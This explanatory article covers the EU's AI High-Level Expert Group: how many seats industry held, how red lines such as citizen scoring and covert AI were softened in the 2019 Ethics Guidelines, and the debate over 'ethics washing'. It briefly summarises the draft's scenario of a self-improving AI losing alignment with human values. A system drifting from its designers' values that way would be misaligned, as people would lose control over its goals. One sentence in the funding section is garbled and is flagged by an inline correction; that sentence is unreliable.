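# Industry members in the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence

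## How the Commission chose the group in 2018 and how many members came from industry

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) advised the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, from June 2018 to July 2020. It published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019 and 33 policy and investment recommendations that June. The Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year, and the members added a self-assessment checklist for AI developers and a paper on how the recommendations might apply in three sectors. Counts of the seats held by business people range from two fifths to half. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later said that industry got the absolute prohibitions removed from the Guidelines, and spoke of "ethics washing". Industry's power to do that depended partly on its number of seats and the group's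 voting rules, both of which are on record.

A Commission expert group advises a department and has no power to make rules. The Commission had around 700 such groups in 2019, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, had coordinated the AI HLEG from inside the Commission, and her article is largely a defence of it. The group was listed as "informal, temporary" in the Commission's register of expert groups, in an entry preserved in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It belonged to DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, which chose the members and ran the secretariat.

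### The call for applications

DG CNECT opened applications for one month on 9 March 2018. Under the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, the group would recommend next steps in AI policy, help the Commission reach a wider public through an online forum called the European AI Alliance, and propose ethics guidelines. The guidelines were to cover fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work, democracy and fundamental rights, including privacy and consumer protection. According to a footnote, the group's work would not bind the Commission to any particular follow-up.

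The call provided for "up to 30 members", of three types. Type A members would sit in a personal capacity and had to act independently and in the public interest. Type B members would represent an interest shared by several stakeholders, not any single stakeholder. Type C members were organisations, which could include universities, companies, trade unions, religious bodies and campaign groups, and each nominated its own representative. DG CNECT could also add public bodies (Type E) without a competition.

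Only Type A applicants had to show that they were free of conflicts of interest. They had to declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, current shareholdings above €10,000, and the interests of close family. A declared interest did not automatically disqualify an applicant. DG CNECT could reject them, bar them from certain discussions, or appoint them as a Type B member instead. Company delegates filled in no such form, understandably, since they are expected to have an interest in their employer. Companies and other Type B and C applicants had to join the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbying organisations.

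DG CNECT committed only to aim, "as far as possible", for a high level of expertise and a "balanced representation of relevant know-how and areas of interest". It set no quota for industry or any other group, so membership numbers alone cannot show that the Commission broke this commitment.

### Counting the business members

On 14 June 2018 the Commission named 52 members, chosen from nearly 500 applications, according to its announcement, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The announcement contains no explanation for why the group was so much larger than 30. The group was large by the Commission's standards. Smuha points to a comparable group, on digital change in the labour market, which had nine experts.

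Four sources give different counts of the business members. Metzinger showed one count on his slides at the European Parliament in March 2019. The journalists Klöver and Fanta gave another that April in *No red lines*, an article published in English by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group whose executive director was one of the expert group's 52 members. The third count comes from *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, an investigation by the Brussels news site EUobserver that another site republished in April 2022. Breton (2022) gave the official count in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, a reply to a written question from the European Parliament.

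| Who counted | Total | Business | Academics | Civil society | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger at the European Parliament | 52 | 23 (44%) | 19 (37%) | 10 (19%) | no separate figure |
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 26 (50%), of which 23 companies | no figure | 10 (19%) | no separate figure |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 (46%) | 21 (38%) | 6 (11%) | 3 (5%) |
| Breton, final membership | 50 | 23 (46%) | 17 (34%) | 6 (12%) | 4 (8%) |

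The totals differ because some members left. Breton explained that the Commission replaced them from a reserve list, where possible with people of a similar profile. EUobserver's total of 56 probably includes everyone who ever served, while Breton's 50 includes only those who were members at the end. Counting public bodies separately reduces the civil society total from ten to six.

The number of industry members depends on whether business associations are counted. A copy of the Commission's member page from July 2018, *europa.eu AI* (2018), names all 52 members with their affiliations. Fifteen are listed by their jobs at companies, including Google, IBM, SAP, Bayer, BMW, AXA and Santander, and VentureBeat's report on the appointments listed the same 15 firms. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who headed the boards of three companies, brings the number to 16. Four more members came from business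 associations: DigitalEurope, which represents the large technology companies in Brussels; Orgalime, for the technology industries; the Federation of German Industries; and the European Digital SME Alliance, for small firms. Including them brings the total to 20, or 38 per cent of the group.

The count reaches 23 only if it includes three people whom the page describes more loosely: Loubna Bouarfa ("machine learning expert"), the consultant Françoise Soulié Fogelman and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. If those three count as business, the other 29 divide naturally into 19 academics and researchers and ten others, which matches the split on Metzinger's slide. So his 23 "companies" very likely include the four associations. Klöver and Fanta, who added associations on top of 23, may have counted some seats twice. Business may also have gained seats in the meantime, since they mention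 Airbus, which is not on the July list. Either way, "half" is the highest estimate, and 44 per cent is the safer figure for the group as the Commission first appointed it.

### Consensus first, then a majority

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence adopted rules of procedure under which members were to agree their texts by consensus "as far as possible". If they voted, a simple majority of the members would decide, so those three seats could matter. Members who voted against or abstained could have a statement of their reasons annexed to the text.

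A majority of the 52 members was 27. If 26 came from business, they would have been one vote short of passing anything on their own, but they could have blocked any proposal by voting together. If 23 came from business, they would have needed four allies to win a vote, and the other 29 members, voting together, could have passed a text over their opposition with two votes to spare.

They never tried it with the Guidelines, which the group adopted by consensus. Smuha reports that every member signed and none used the right to dissent, although according to a note on the document's first page, not every member agrees with every statement in it. She argues that consensus kept any one stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. She adds that members often did not divide along stakeholder lines on the most controversial points.

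This is right about imposing a text, but consensus works differently for members who want to keep something out. A firm prohibition needs everybody's assent, so a member who opposes it only has to keep objecting until the rest give way or risk a vote. Any sizeable bloc can do this, including academics and consumer groups, but it favours whoever prefers the weaker text. Smuha's examples of splits that cut across the groups are artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can) and a proposed principle of beneficence. Companies had no obvious common stake in either, so the examples are of limited help in judging what happened over prohibitions.

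Members also influenced the texts by drafting them. The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), a set of slides for a session in Helsinki that October, lists two rapporteurs for each of the four planned parts of the Guidelines, and four of the eight came from business. Two academics were responsible for the part on core values. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the director of DigitalEurope, and Saskia Steinacker of Bayer were responsible for the practical checklist. Bonefeld-Dahl also shared the recommendations' chapter on regulation with Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation. Some of these pairings look like deliberate matches of opposites, and others do not. For help with fact-finding, the slides refer rapporteurs to the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture, among others.

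The rules also made the group's deliberations confidential unless a majority of members and DG CNECT agreed otherwise. DG CNECT had to publish minutes, but most of what outsiders know about who objected to what comes from members who later talked to journalists.

### Complaints about balance

Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that the group was "too industry-dominated" for its mandate. As an example, she linked the German software company SAP to three seats: those of its machine-learning chief Markus Noga, DigitalEurope, and Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The member page confirms the links through Noga and Ala-Pietilä. Google, also a DigitalEurope member, had two such links by the same reasoning. Pachl also found it remarkable that no academic expert on data protection had a seat, given how closely AI depends on data. None of the academics on the July list has data protection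 in their job description.

The complaint that the group had too few ethicists depends more on definitions. Metzinger counted "only 4 philosophers" in his slides, and Klöver and Fanta also found four experts in ethics. The member page mentions ethics or philosophy in the descriptions of eight people, including a roboticist and two law professors. Four is a fair count of those whose main discipline is philosophy or ethics.

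Thiébaut Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called the number of civil society representatives, six, "very, very low" and said that the process was not democratic. EUobserver reports that ETUC struggled to get in and got its seat only when a smaller union under its umbrella withdrew. This must have happened before or very close to the public announcement, because VentureBeat's report of the appointments already names ETUC. Weber also complained that "we don't even know the criteria", which is only partly right. The call set out selection criteria, such as relevant experience and good English, but DG CNECT did not disclose how it weighed one interest against another.

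According to EUobserver, internal documents show that the Commission first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. If so, the balance changed either deliberately or through drift as the group grew from 30 to 52 members, but it is unclear which. In a March 2026 request titled *AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*, the researcher Manon Sebah asked DG CNECT for the selection committee's minutes, its guidelines on public and private balance, and the list of rejected applicants. DG CNECT missed its extended deadline in April and later sent several batches of attachments, but the request's public page does not show their contents.

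### Technology money outside the business seats

Counting members by employer also leaves out industry funding. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members worked at institutions with financial ties, often worth millions of euros, to large technology companies. The institutions include the technical universities of Munich, Vienna and Delft, and the research institutes Inria, Fraunhofer and DFKI.

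Two members had more personal ties to technology companies. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, ran a Digital Ethics Lab with money from Google and Microsoft, and declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles that he published while on the group. In 2019 he also joined a Google advisory council, which the company cancelled about a week after announcing it. Andrea Renda held the "Google Chair" in digital innovation at the College of Europe from 2017 to 2020. At the same time, he was a senior fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank where Google, Facebook and Microsoft were paying members.

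Both men denied that any of this affected their advice. Floridi said that he worked "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Renda said that Google had no part in selecting him for the chair and never interfered, and that he had acted as an independent member throughout. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that critics of the industry are less likely to apply for posts it pays for, so people friendly to it end up over-represented among the available experts even if the money changes no one's mind.

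Abdalla's point seems to me-too claims of bribery what a sampling error is to a forged ballot.

[Correction: the preceding one-sentence paragraph is garbled and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

Abdalla worries about who enters the pool of experts, and that concern could be valid even if no expert changed an opinion for money. It is hard to test on one group. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat on the group, also takes money from technology companies, but says it criticised the industry's dominance and pushed for regulation. A company's tie to a large university is even weaker evidence of what one professor there thinks.

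The declarations of interest should have settled some of this, at least for Type A members, because the form asked about research funding for both the applicant and their institution. Breton told Parliament that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations, but the Commission refused to show them to EUobserver, saying they contained personal data. The call had said that the forms would be public for as long as a member held the appointment. A refusal after July 2020 would not break the literal terms of the call, but outsiders have only the Commission's word that it checked the forms.

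### The Commission's defence

A Commission spokesperson told EUobserver that the members brought many disciplines, diverse views and a balance of gender and geography, and that there were few ethicists because the work "didn't only focus on ethics". Breton similarly argued that the group needed people who knew research, deployment, business and law, because it had to write investment and policy recommendations as well as guidelines, and even the guidelines went beyond ethics. He added that the group needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors, which meant including a good number of them. Smuha adds a practical reason for including companies, which is that they would have to apply the voluntary guidelines.

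This is a decent argument for including a bank, a carmaker and a telecoms operator, but a weaker one for giving business 23 seats and civil society six, since workers, consumers and disabled people differ from one another at least as much as companies do. Breton's list of the knowledge the group needed also includes data protection, the field in which Pachl had found no academic expert.

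## How the red lines left the Ethics Guidelines, June 2018 to April 2019

The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. They are advice for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, and they start from three conditions: a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust. From the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and human rights law more broadly, the members drew four principles. These are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which means that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. The members then turned the principles into seven requirements:

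- human agency and oversight, including an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights
- technical robustness and safety, including resistance to attack and a fallback plan
- privacy and data governance, including the quality of the data
- transparency, including explanations of decisions
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for disabled people
- societal and environmental wellbeing, including effects on democracy
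- accountability, including audits and redress for people whom a system harms

The third chapter is an assessment list of questions developers can use to check their systems against each requirement. Compliance with the guidelines was voluntary. *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), a chapter Smuha wrote with the legal scholar Karen Yeung, is less favourable about this than her 2019 article. It says the Commission chose voluntary guidelines in keeping with industry's warnings that legislation would stifle innovation.

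The seven requirements mostly concern how to build and run a system. A developer could satisfy many of them, at least on paper, with a well-tested and carefully documented system for ranking citizens. Red lines would have settled whether anyone should build such a system at all.

### The list of red lines

Two members, Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, were assigned to draw the red lines. Bergmann developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Bergmann held several workshops and drew up a list of things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind associated with China, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and covert AI, meaning systems that hide that they are machines.

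*The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021), a repost of a 2019 press report, also describes a request to Metzinger and one other member for a list of prohibited uses. Both accounts come from Metzinger, but a leaked early draft of the guidelines supports them. The law firm Freshfields, which took part in workshops the group held, quotes the draft's section "Red Lines for the application of AI", a non-exhaustive list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory".

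Bergmann, one of the two people who drafted the prohibitions, worked for a company, which makes it harder to treat the business members as a single bloc.

### From "should not happen" to "critical concerns"

On 18 December 2018, four days after a two-day meeting, the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for public consultation. The list of uses was now headed "Critical concerns raised by AI". The members wrote that they had not agreed how far these uses raised concerns. They asked the public for help with this question and warned that they might shorten the list.

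The public cannot have caused this first change, from prohibitions to concerns, because the consultation only opened with the draft, which already included it. Freshfields gave the closing date as 18 January, but the consultation ran until 1 February 2019 and drew over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

In the final text, one section covers first AI's opportunities, for instance in health and climate policy, and then the concerns. The four proposed red lines had different outcomes between December and April.

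| Proposed red line | Draft of 18 December 2018 | Final text of 8 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Governments should "never" do it systematically (chapter on rights); a concern if done without consent and against fundamental rights (list of concerns) | No "never"; a concern for public authorities and private actors alike; any scoring needs a clear justification |
| Automated identification | A strong concern unless existing law or core values clearly warrant it | Existing law must clearly warrant it |
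| Covert AI | People always have to know whether they are dealing with a machine | People should always know |
| Autonomous weapons | A fundamental ethical concern; the group backs the European Parliament's call for a binding common position | The same concern and the same support |

The December draft took two inconsistent positions on citizen scoring. In the chapter on fundamental rights, the members wrote that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." A few pages later, in the list of concerns, they discussed "normative" scoring, which rates a person's general moral character, and called large-scale scoring by public authorities a danger to freedom and autonomy, especially where it was disproportionate or conflicted with fundamental rights. The first statement was a real prohibition that had survived the change of heading, perhaps because nobody had noticed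 it, but it was gone by April.

In other respects the April wording on scoring is stricter. It covers private actors as well as public authorities, which counts against the view that companies simply edited the section to suit themselves. The words "without consent" are gone from the heading, so a citizen's agreement no longer seems enough to make scoring acceptable. The members also added that any form of citizen scoring can cause people to lose their autonomy, and that transparency alone does not make it fair. However, they accepted scoring that is justified, proportionate and fair, and they narrowed the duty to build in an opt-out. A government that wanted to score its citizens would have found April's conditions demanding, but the December wording had ruled out such scoring with the word "never".

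The passage on identification covers facial recognition and other biometric methods, including lie detection and the reading of personality from tiny facial movements. The members did not want to rule these out in either version. They accepted that identifying people could be desirable, for example to detect fraud or terrorist financing, and distinguished targeted from mass surveillance. In December, they allowed identification to be justified by existing law or "the protection of core values", which is a broad phrase. In April they accepted only existing law, but they also dropped the default assumption that a person has not consented, and asked instead for practical ways to give meaningful consent where consent is the legal basis. A firm selling facial recognition to the police would have lost its market under the leaked draft's heading. Under the later versions, it needed a justification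 based on existing law or, in December, on core values.

Lawyers may have been responsible for some of this tightening. Commenters complained that the December draft confused ethics with law, and Smuha reports that the group responded by setting up a small legal task force to review the text. That would explain why the final wording on identification relies so heavily on existing law, but not why the word "never" was removed.

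### Who is said to have removed them

Metzinger told EUobserver that after several meetings on the red lines, the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, instructed him to remove all references to "non-negotiable" uses of AI. He also described an ultimatum from industry representatives: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." EUobserver's article does not name the representatives or make clear whether the word was "non-negotiable" or "red lines". Neither expression appears in the final Guidelines.

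Ursula Pachl of BEUC, another member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta that industry members, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope, tried to play down the risks of AI. She said Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Two members say independently that industry pushed the term out, and the drafts show that it was removed. This is fairly good evidence of pressure. Metzinger is the only source for the chair's instruction and the ultimatum. Ala-Pietilä, the chair, was a former Nokia executive, but his instruction could have a explanation other than loyalty to business. He had to get 52 people to agree on a text within months, which gave him reason to drop a word that might make some of them leave, whether or not they came from industry.

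If companies did threaten to leave, the threat would have been unusually powerful. In December the group was still planning a way for companies and others to formally endorse the Guidelines. Few would have endorsed a voluntary code after the business members had quit the group writing it, so those members could do more damage by leaving than by voting against the text.

Metzinger later broadened his complaint in *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview in Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine for academics. He said that business representatives above all had stopped more serious ethical approaches early on. He also said that he had failed to get many of his proposals into the group's papers, such as his call for professorships in applied ethics. Companies had no obvious reason to oppose that proposal, so some of his defeats may have been the kind any member of a 52-person committee should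 expect.

The group also faced outside pressure for a more positive text. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a technology policy think tank, wrote in its consultation response that a negative tone could put European students off careers in AI, and that the Guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". According to Smuha, other commenters found the draft too optimistic. The opportunities now placed before the concerns look like a concession to those who wanted a more positive text, though members of the group may have wanted them too.

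The companies did not get everything they asked for. Sources told EUobserver that Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, had proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text. Thiébaut Weber of ETUC recalled the answer as "sorry – but no". Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, said that there was nothing wrong with Google's guidelines themselves, but that the company's conduct "made people mad". Uszkoreit did not respond to EUobserver's request for comment. At one of their first meetings, the members had also argued over whether to write the Guidelines in Google Docs, and they chose another system.

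The group lost nothing by rejecting Google's text, since it could write its own, but some members might have left if it had kept the red lines.

### The long-term risks

The December draft also had a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns", and its removal followed a different pattern. The members described these scenarios as speculative and perhaps very improbable, but potentially very harmful. In the footnotes they explained three of them:

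- **Artificial consciousness.** There is no widely accepted theory of consciousness, but a machine with subjective experience might suffer, and might need rights. Laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build one.
- **Artificial moral agents.** These are systems that reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them, which could make it harder to hold humans responsible.
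- **Self-improving general AI.** A system able to design its own, more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same through the process.

The members asked for research to reduce the uncertainty and said that work on self-improving AI should meet safety conditions, but they did not ask for a ban on any of this. Among themselves, they labelled the subsection "highly controversial".

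Smuha writes that members were still arguing about general AI and moral agents in the last hour of their meeting on 18 and 19 March 2019, the last before they adopted the Guidelines. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved attention, but they disagreed over whether these scenarios counted as such risks. The consultation had not helped, because the commenters were split in the same way.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström helped Metzinger from outside the group with text for the Guidelines towards the end of the drafting, but none of it made the final version, as Haggstrom (2019) recounts in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A short paragraph remained, recommending regular assessments of long-term concerns, with a footnote recording that some members took general AI and artificial consciousness seriously while many others thought them unrealistic.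 Klöver and Fanta exaggerate slightly when they write that the section disappeared completely except for the footnote, but the explanations of what might go wrong did disappear.

The two people who reportedly threatened to leave over this subsection, Luciano Floridi and the AI ethics specialist Virginia Dignum, were academics. Klöver and Fanta do not say who told them about the threats, and they quote neither Floridi nor Dignum. If the report is right, industry's share of the seats does not explain this cut, or at least not by itself. Floridi's laboratory received money from Google and Microsoft, but nothing in the record connects it with his position on artificial consciousness, and many researchers without such funding thought the scenarios far-fetched in 2019.

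Floridi and Dignum also had leverage unrelated to companies. The five principles in the December draft came from AI4People, a project whose framework paper lists Floridi as first author and Dignum as a co-author. The group later dropped beneficence, or "do good", but kept the other four in modified form. Publishing a framework after two of the people behind it had walked out would have been embarrassing.

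If both reports are right, academics as well as industry got their way by threatening to leave, though the companies had more people whose departure would have hurt the group.

### What remained absolute

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document". But in the final text the members wrote that certain fundamental rights and related principles are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", and gave human dignity as an example. They also wrote that developers should not go ahead with a system "in that form" if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off.

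This gives much less protection than a list of banned uses. Developers would know not to build a citizen scoring system if the Guidelines forbade it, but if they read only that dignity is absolute, they must first decide whether a particular system violates it, and they have every incentive to decide that it does not. People also disagree in good faith about what dignity requires, and the Guidelines gave nobody the power to settle the matter. Even a developer who found a violation could change the design and try again.

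Not everything became negotiable. Under the Guidelines, a developer who acknowledges that a system violates human dignity cannot offset the violation with greater accuracy or lower costs. This rule was new. Smuha explains that the group added its section on trade-offs after commenters asked what to do when principles conflict. In December the members had written only that there was "no set way" to deal with such conflicts, and suggested returning to the principles and the EU's treaties for help.

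## Thomas Metzinger's charge of ethics washing and the replies to it

Thomas Metzinger criticised the Guidelines in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel within a day of their release. He called them "a compromise of which I am not proud" and, in the same sentence, the best in the world on the subject. He thought their legal basis in European values was excellent and their abstract principles "at least acceptable".

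Metzinger first objected to the term "trustworthy AI", which he called "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that an unethical company or government will do more harm if its AI is robust and well made. He concluded that the phrase was really about developing future markets, and that the ethics debates were "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* includes long extracts from his article, including this passage.

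He called the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". In his view, the members had ignored long-term risks, used rhetoric to hide how hard it is to explain AI decisions, and pretended to know things nobody knows. He wrote that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time", which distracts the public and delays effective regulation. He therefore wanted universities and civil society to take the process out of industry's hands. He looked to the next Commission, due to start work after the summer, for new red lines. He considered the United States morally discredited and China too far advanced in mass surveillance.

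He also praised the Guidelines repeatedly. In his slides for the European Parliament that March, he wrote that they were "much better than anything China or the USA have". In April he again called them the best available, at a conference of university leaders in Paris, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). This praise is compatible with his charge, since a group can weaken a text and still produce something better than its few rivals. But it makes "decorations" hard to take literally, and the amount of useful work the companies let into the Guidelines suggests that they wanted more than to distract people.

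### What "ethics washing" means

Metzinger's slides define ethics washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay or avoid regulation, deter others from it, or offer a substitute for it. By this definition, whether a code of ethics is ethics washing depends on its backers' intentions, not on the quality of the code.

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics washing" to a talk that Chris Marsden gave on 29 May 2018, a month before the group's first meeting. Wagner applied it to the Commission's plan for ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission did not simply call for those rights to be implemented. He feared that they would become "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could enforce and which the Commission would turn into law only after frequent and well-publicised violations. This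 objection does not depend on companies having seats in the group.

Wagner also set out conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously. The group met some of them by consulting the public and explaining how the Guidelines related to existing law. It did less well on transparent decision-making because its deliberations were confidential. The Guidelines also provided no independent oversight of the companies that adopted them.

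Luciano Floridi, another member, used more precise terms in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019). "Ethics bluewashing" is making misleading claims or taking superficial measures that make an organisation look more ethical than it is, and "ethics lobbying" is exploiting ethics to delay, weaken or avoid necessary legislation. Metzinger's definition of ethics washing describes lobbying, but much of his evidence, such as the vagueness of the text, would support only the accusation of bluewashing.

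### Can a machine be trustworthy?

*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’* (Freiman, 2022) treats Metzinger's objection to the name "trustworthy AI" separately from his charge against the group. The objection does not depend on anything industry did. Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. People rely on a machine because it usually works, but when they trust a friend, they expect the friend to care about being counted on, and they can feel betrayed if the friend lets them down. An AI system cannot betray its users even when it fails them, so Mark Ryan, a philosopher Freiman discusses, proposed the term "reliable AI" instead. Others reply that people also trust guide dogs, prostheses and institutions.

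The members had already responded to this objection in the final text. Smuha points to a new paragraph explaining that trustworthiness covers the people who develop, deploy and use a system, as well as the system itself. This deals with Metzinger's example, because a lawless government's surveillance system would not be "trustworthy AI" however well it worked. Customers may still take the phrase as a quality label for the product alone, though.

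Metzinger also called trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry". Freiman could not trace who coined the term, but he links its popularity to the group's first draft.

### Seats and red lines

The charge against industry is that it had too many seats, got the red lines removed, and did so to delay legislation. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

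Business had about 44 per cent of the seats. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), issued the day the Guidelines were published, its director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, welcomed them as the work of a "very diverse" group with members from all types of backgrounds. This is the obvious reply to Metzinger, though she was not answering him. Smuha adds that the members came from 28 countries and that 44 per cent of the experts were women. These points are compatible with Metzinger's complaint, since a group can be diverse in nationality and gender and still have more than twice as many members from business as from civil society. Molavi (2019), in a law journal article, also questioned the group's diversity.

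The same 52 people wrote a checklist that companies would have to use and decided which of those companies' products should not be sold. An industry share of 44 per cent seems reasonable for writing the checklist but high for deciding what should not be sold.

Metzinger's 2019 account of the red lines is milder than the one he later gave EUobserver, in which the chair instructed him to remove "non-negotiable" and industry representatives threatened to leave. Nexa's *Articolo What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, a message on an Italian mailing list, reproduces the passage from his 2019 article. In it, the "friendly" chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked him "in a gentle voice" whether they could remove "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, and members interested in a "positive vision", then "vehemently insisted" that "Red Lines" be removed too. Both accounts could be true, but the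 2019 one was written much closer to the events, and it does not blame industry alone. Pachl separately confirms that industry pushed for the removal.

Metzinger also wrote that three red lines had disappeared and the rest had been "watered down". The four red lines he described to Klöver and Fanta all appear in the final text as concerns, so the missing three must be others. They may be the three long-term scenarios from the December draft. If so, industry was not alone in opposing them, given the reported threats from Floridi and Dignum.

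Metzinger did not use his right to dissent, so his objections reached the public through the press and not through the group's own document.

### Was industry buying time?

Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for the chapter on regulation. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed Pachl, report that the preliminary talks on it were heated and that DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws. In November 2018 the group suspended work on the chapter, fearing that it would not finish the Guidelines in time. Klöver and Fanta concluded that the pause served DigitalEurope and its companies well. The suspended work was the group's advice on legislation, not the Commission's own lawmaking, though Klöver and Fanta call it "the discussion on laws".

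The pause is the most concrete evidence of delay, and it has an innocent explanation. The group had nine months to produce the Guidelines while working on the recommendations, and Smuha reports that members heavily criticised this timetable. The pause was also nearly over when Klöver and Fanta wrote about it. The schedule in the March slides put the recommendations on the agenda for 18 and 19 March and reserved meetings on 8 and 10 April for them. The group published them on 26 June, within the Commission's deadline. The pause therefore gained companies no extra months, but it left members less time to work out proposals for binding rules, which may have suited members who did not want any.

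The members wrote in the Guidelines that they did not intend to replace present or future regulation, "nor do they aim to deter the introduction thereof". Smuha explains that they restated this after some commenters saw signs of ethics washing in the draft. She adds that nobody had declared a moratorium on new laws, that the Commission was reviewing existing ones, and that its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. In her view, critics of the Guidelines' voluntary status should have complained to the Commission, which had asked for voluntary guidelines. The Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021.

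Neither the disclaimer nor the law shows whether industry members wanted to delay regulation. A company with that aim could have accepted the disclaimer without giving anything up. The proposal shows that nobody had prevented legislation, but companies could still have tried to delay it, and may have succeeded for a while. The two-year gap between the Guidelines and the proposal does not prove Metzinger's point either. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission had promised to assess whether existing rules were adequate, and it had no draft AI law to delay.

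Evidence of motive would be something like an internal memo, or a member's admission that an employer had backed the Guidelines to gain time. The members' published accounts contain nothing of the kind. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley whose researchers routinely heard people at ethics events present self-regulation as a way to stave off government rules. This makes the motive plausible in Brussels too, but it is not evidence of what these members wanted.

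Christoph Lütge would say that motives matter less than Metzinger thinks. Lütge headed a new AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich, funded by a $7.5 million gift from Facebook, which Metzinger had criticised as insincere. "What counts for ethics is the outcome", Lütge told Times Higher Education. He had an interest in taking this view, since a company funded his centre. But he has a point, because a reader can judge whether the Guidelines needed red lines without knowing why they were removed.

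### Warnings against "ethics bashing"

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that technology companies use ethics as a cover. But she warns that the companies' critics have begun to treat moral philosophy itself as public relations, which she calls "ethics bashing". She sees ethics as a way of examining policies, including self-regulation, without committing anyone to a particular one. Floridi similarly worried that the mere suspicion of ethics lobbying could discredit all self-regulation, which he considered useful where no law exists or where a law needs interpreting. He also defended the Guidelines, which he had helped to write, as a public standard that makes it harder for companies to pick whatever principles suit them.

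These warnings apply more to some of Metzinger's readers than to Metzinger, who wanted more ethics. In his slides he proposed spending 12.5 per cent of the AI investment on a European ethics hub and a network across all European universities. He represented the European University Association in the group. Universities therefore stood to gain from his plan, much as companies did from weaker rules, but his account of the meetings may still be accurate.

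### Who agreed with him, and what later accounts add

Olle Häggström, who had helped Metzinger with drafting, endorsed the article the day after the Guidelines appeared. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and agreed that industry used ethical debate to buy time. As an outsider, he could not vouch for what members said in the meetings.

The consumer organisations agreed with Metzinger that law was needed. "Ethics are not enforceable protections", Pachl said in BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step*. ANEC, which represents consumers in technical standard-setting, supported the Guidelines only as a beginning, as did BEUC and Access Now, according to ANEC's *AI ethic guidance a first step*. This position does not require believing that industry was acting in bad faith.

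In 2020 Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, made a new complaint in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background. They called the group's few ethicists "nothing but a fig leaf", but this time they mainly blamed the Commission, which had published its White Paper on AI, a policy paper, without waiting for the group's final results. The members had to read about it in the press.

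In his 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger said that the companies wanted only voluntary commitments, staged "pseudo-debates" to buy time, and openly threatened to leave Europe if it regulated them. But he conceded that business had one good argument, that strict standards could drive research to countries with lax ones. He also suggested that academic philosophers had reacted too slowly, and he still thought the basic European idea was exactly right. In *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) blamed "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" for dismissing artificial consciousness when the Guidelines came out.

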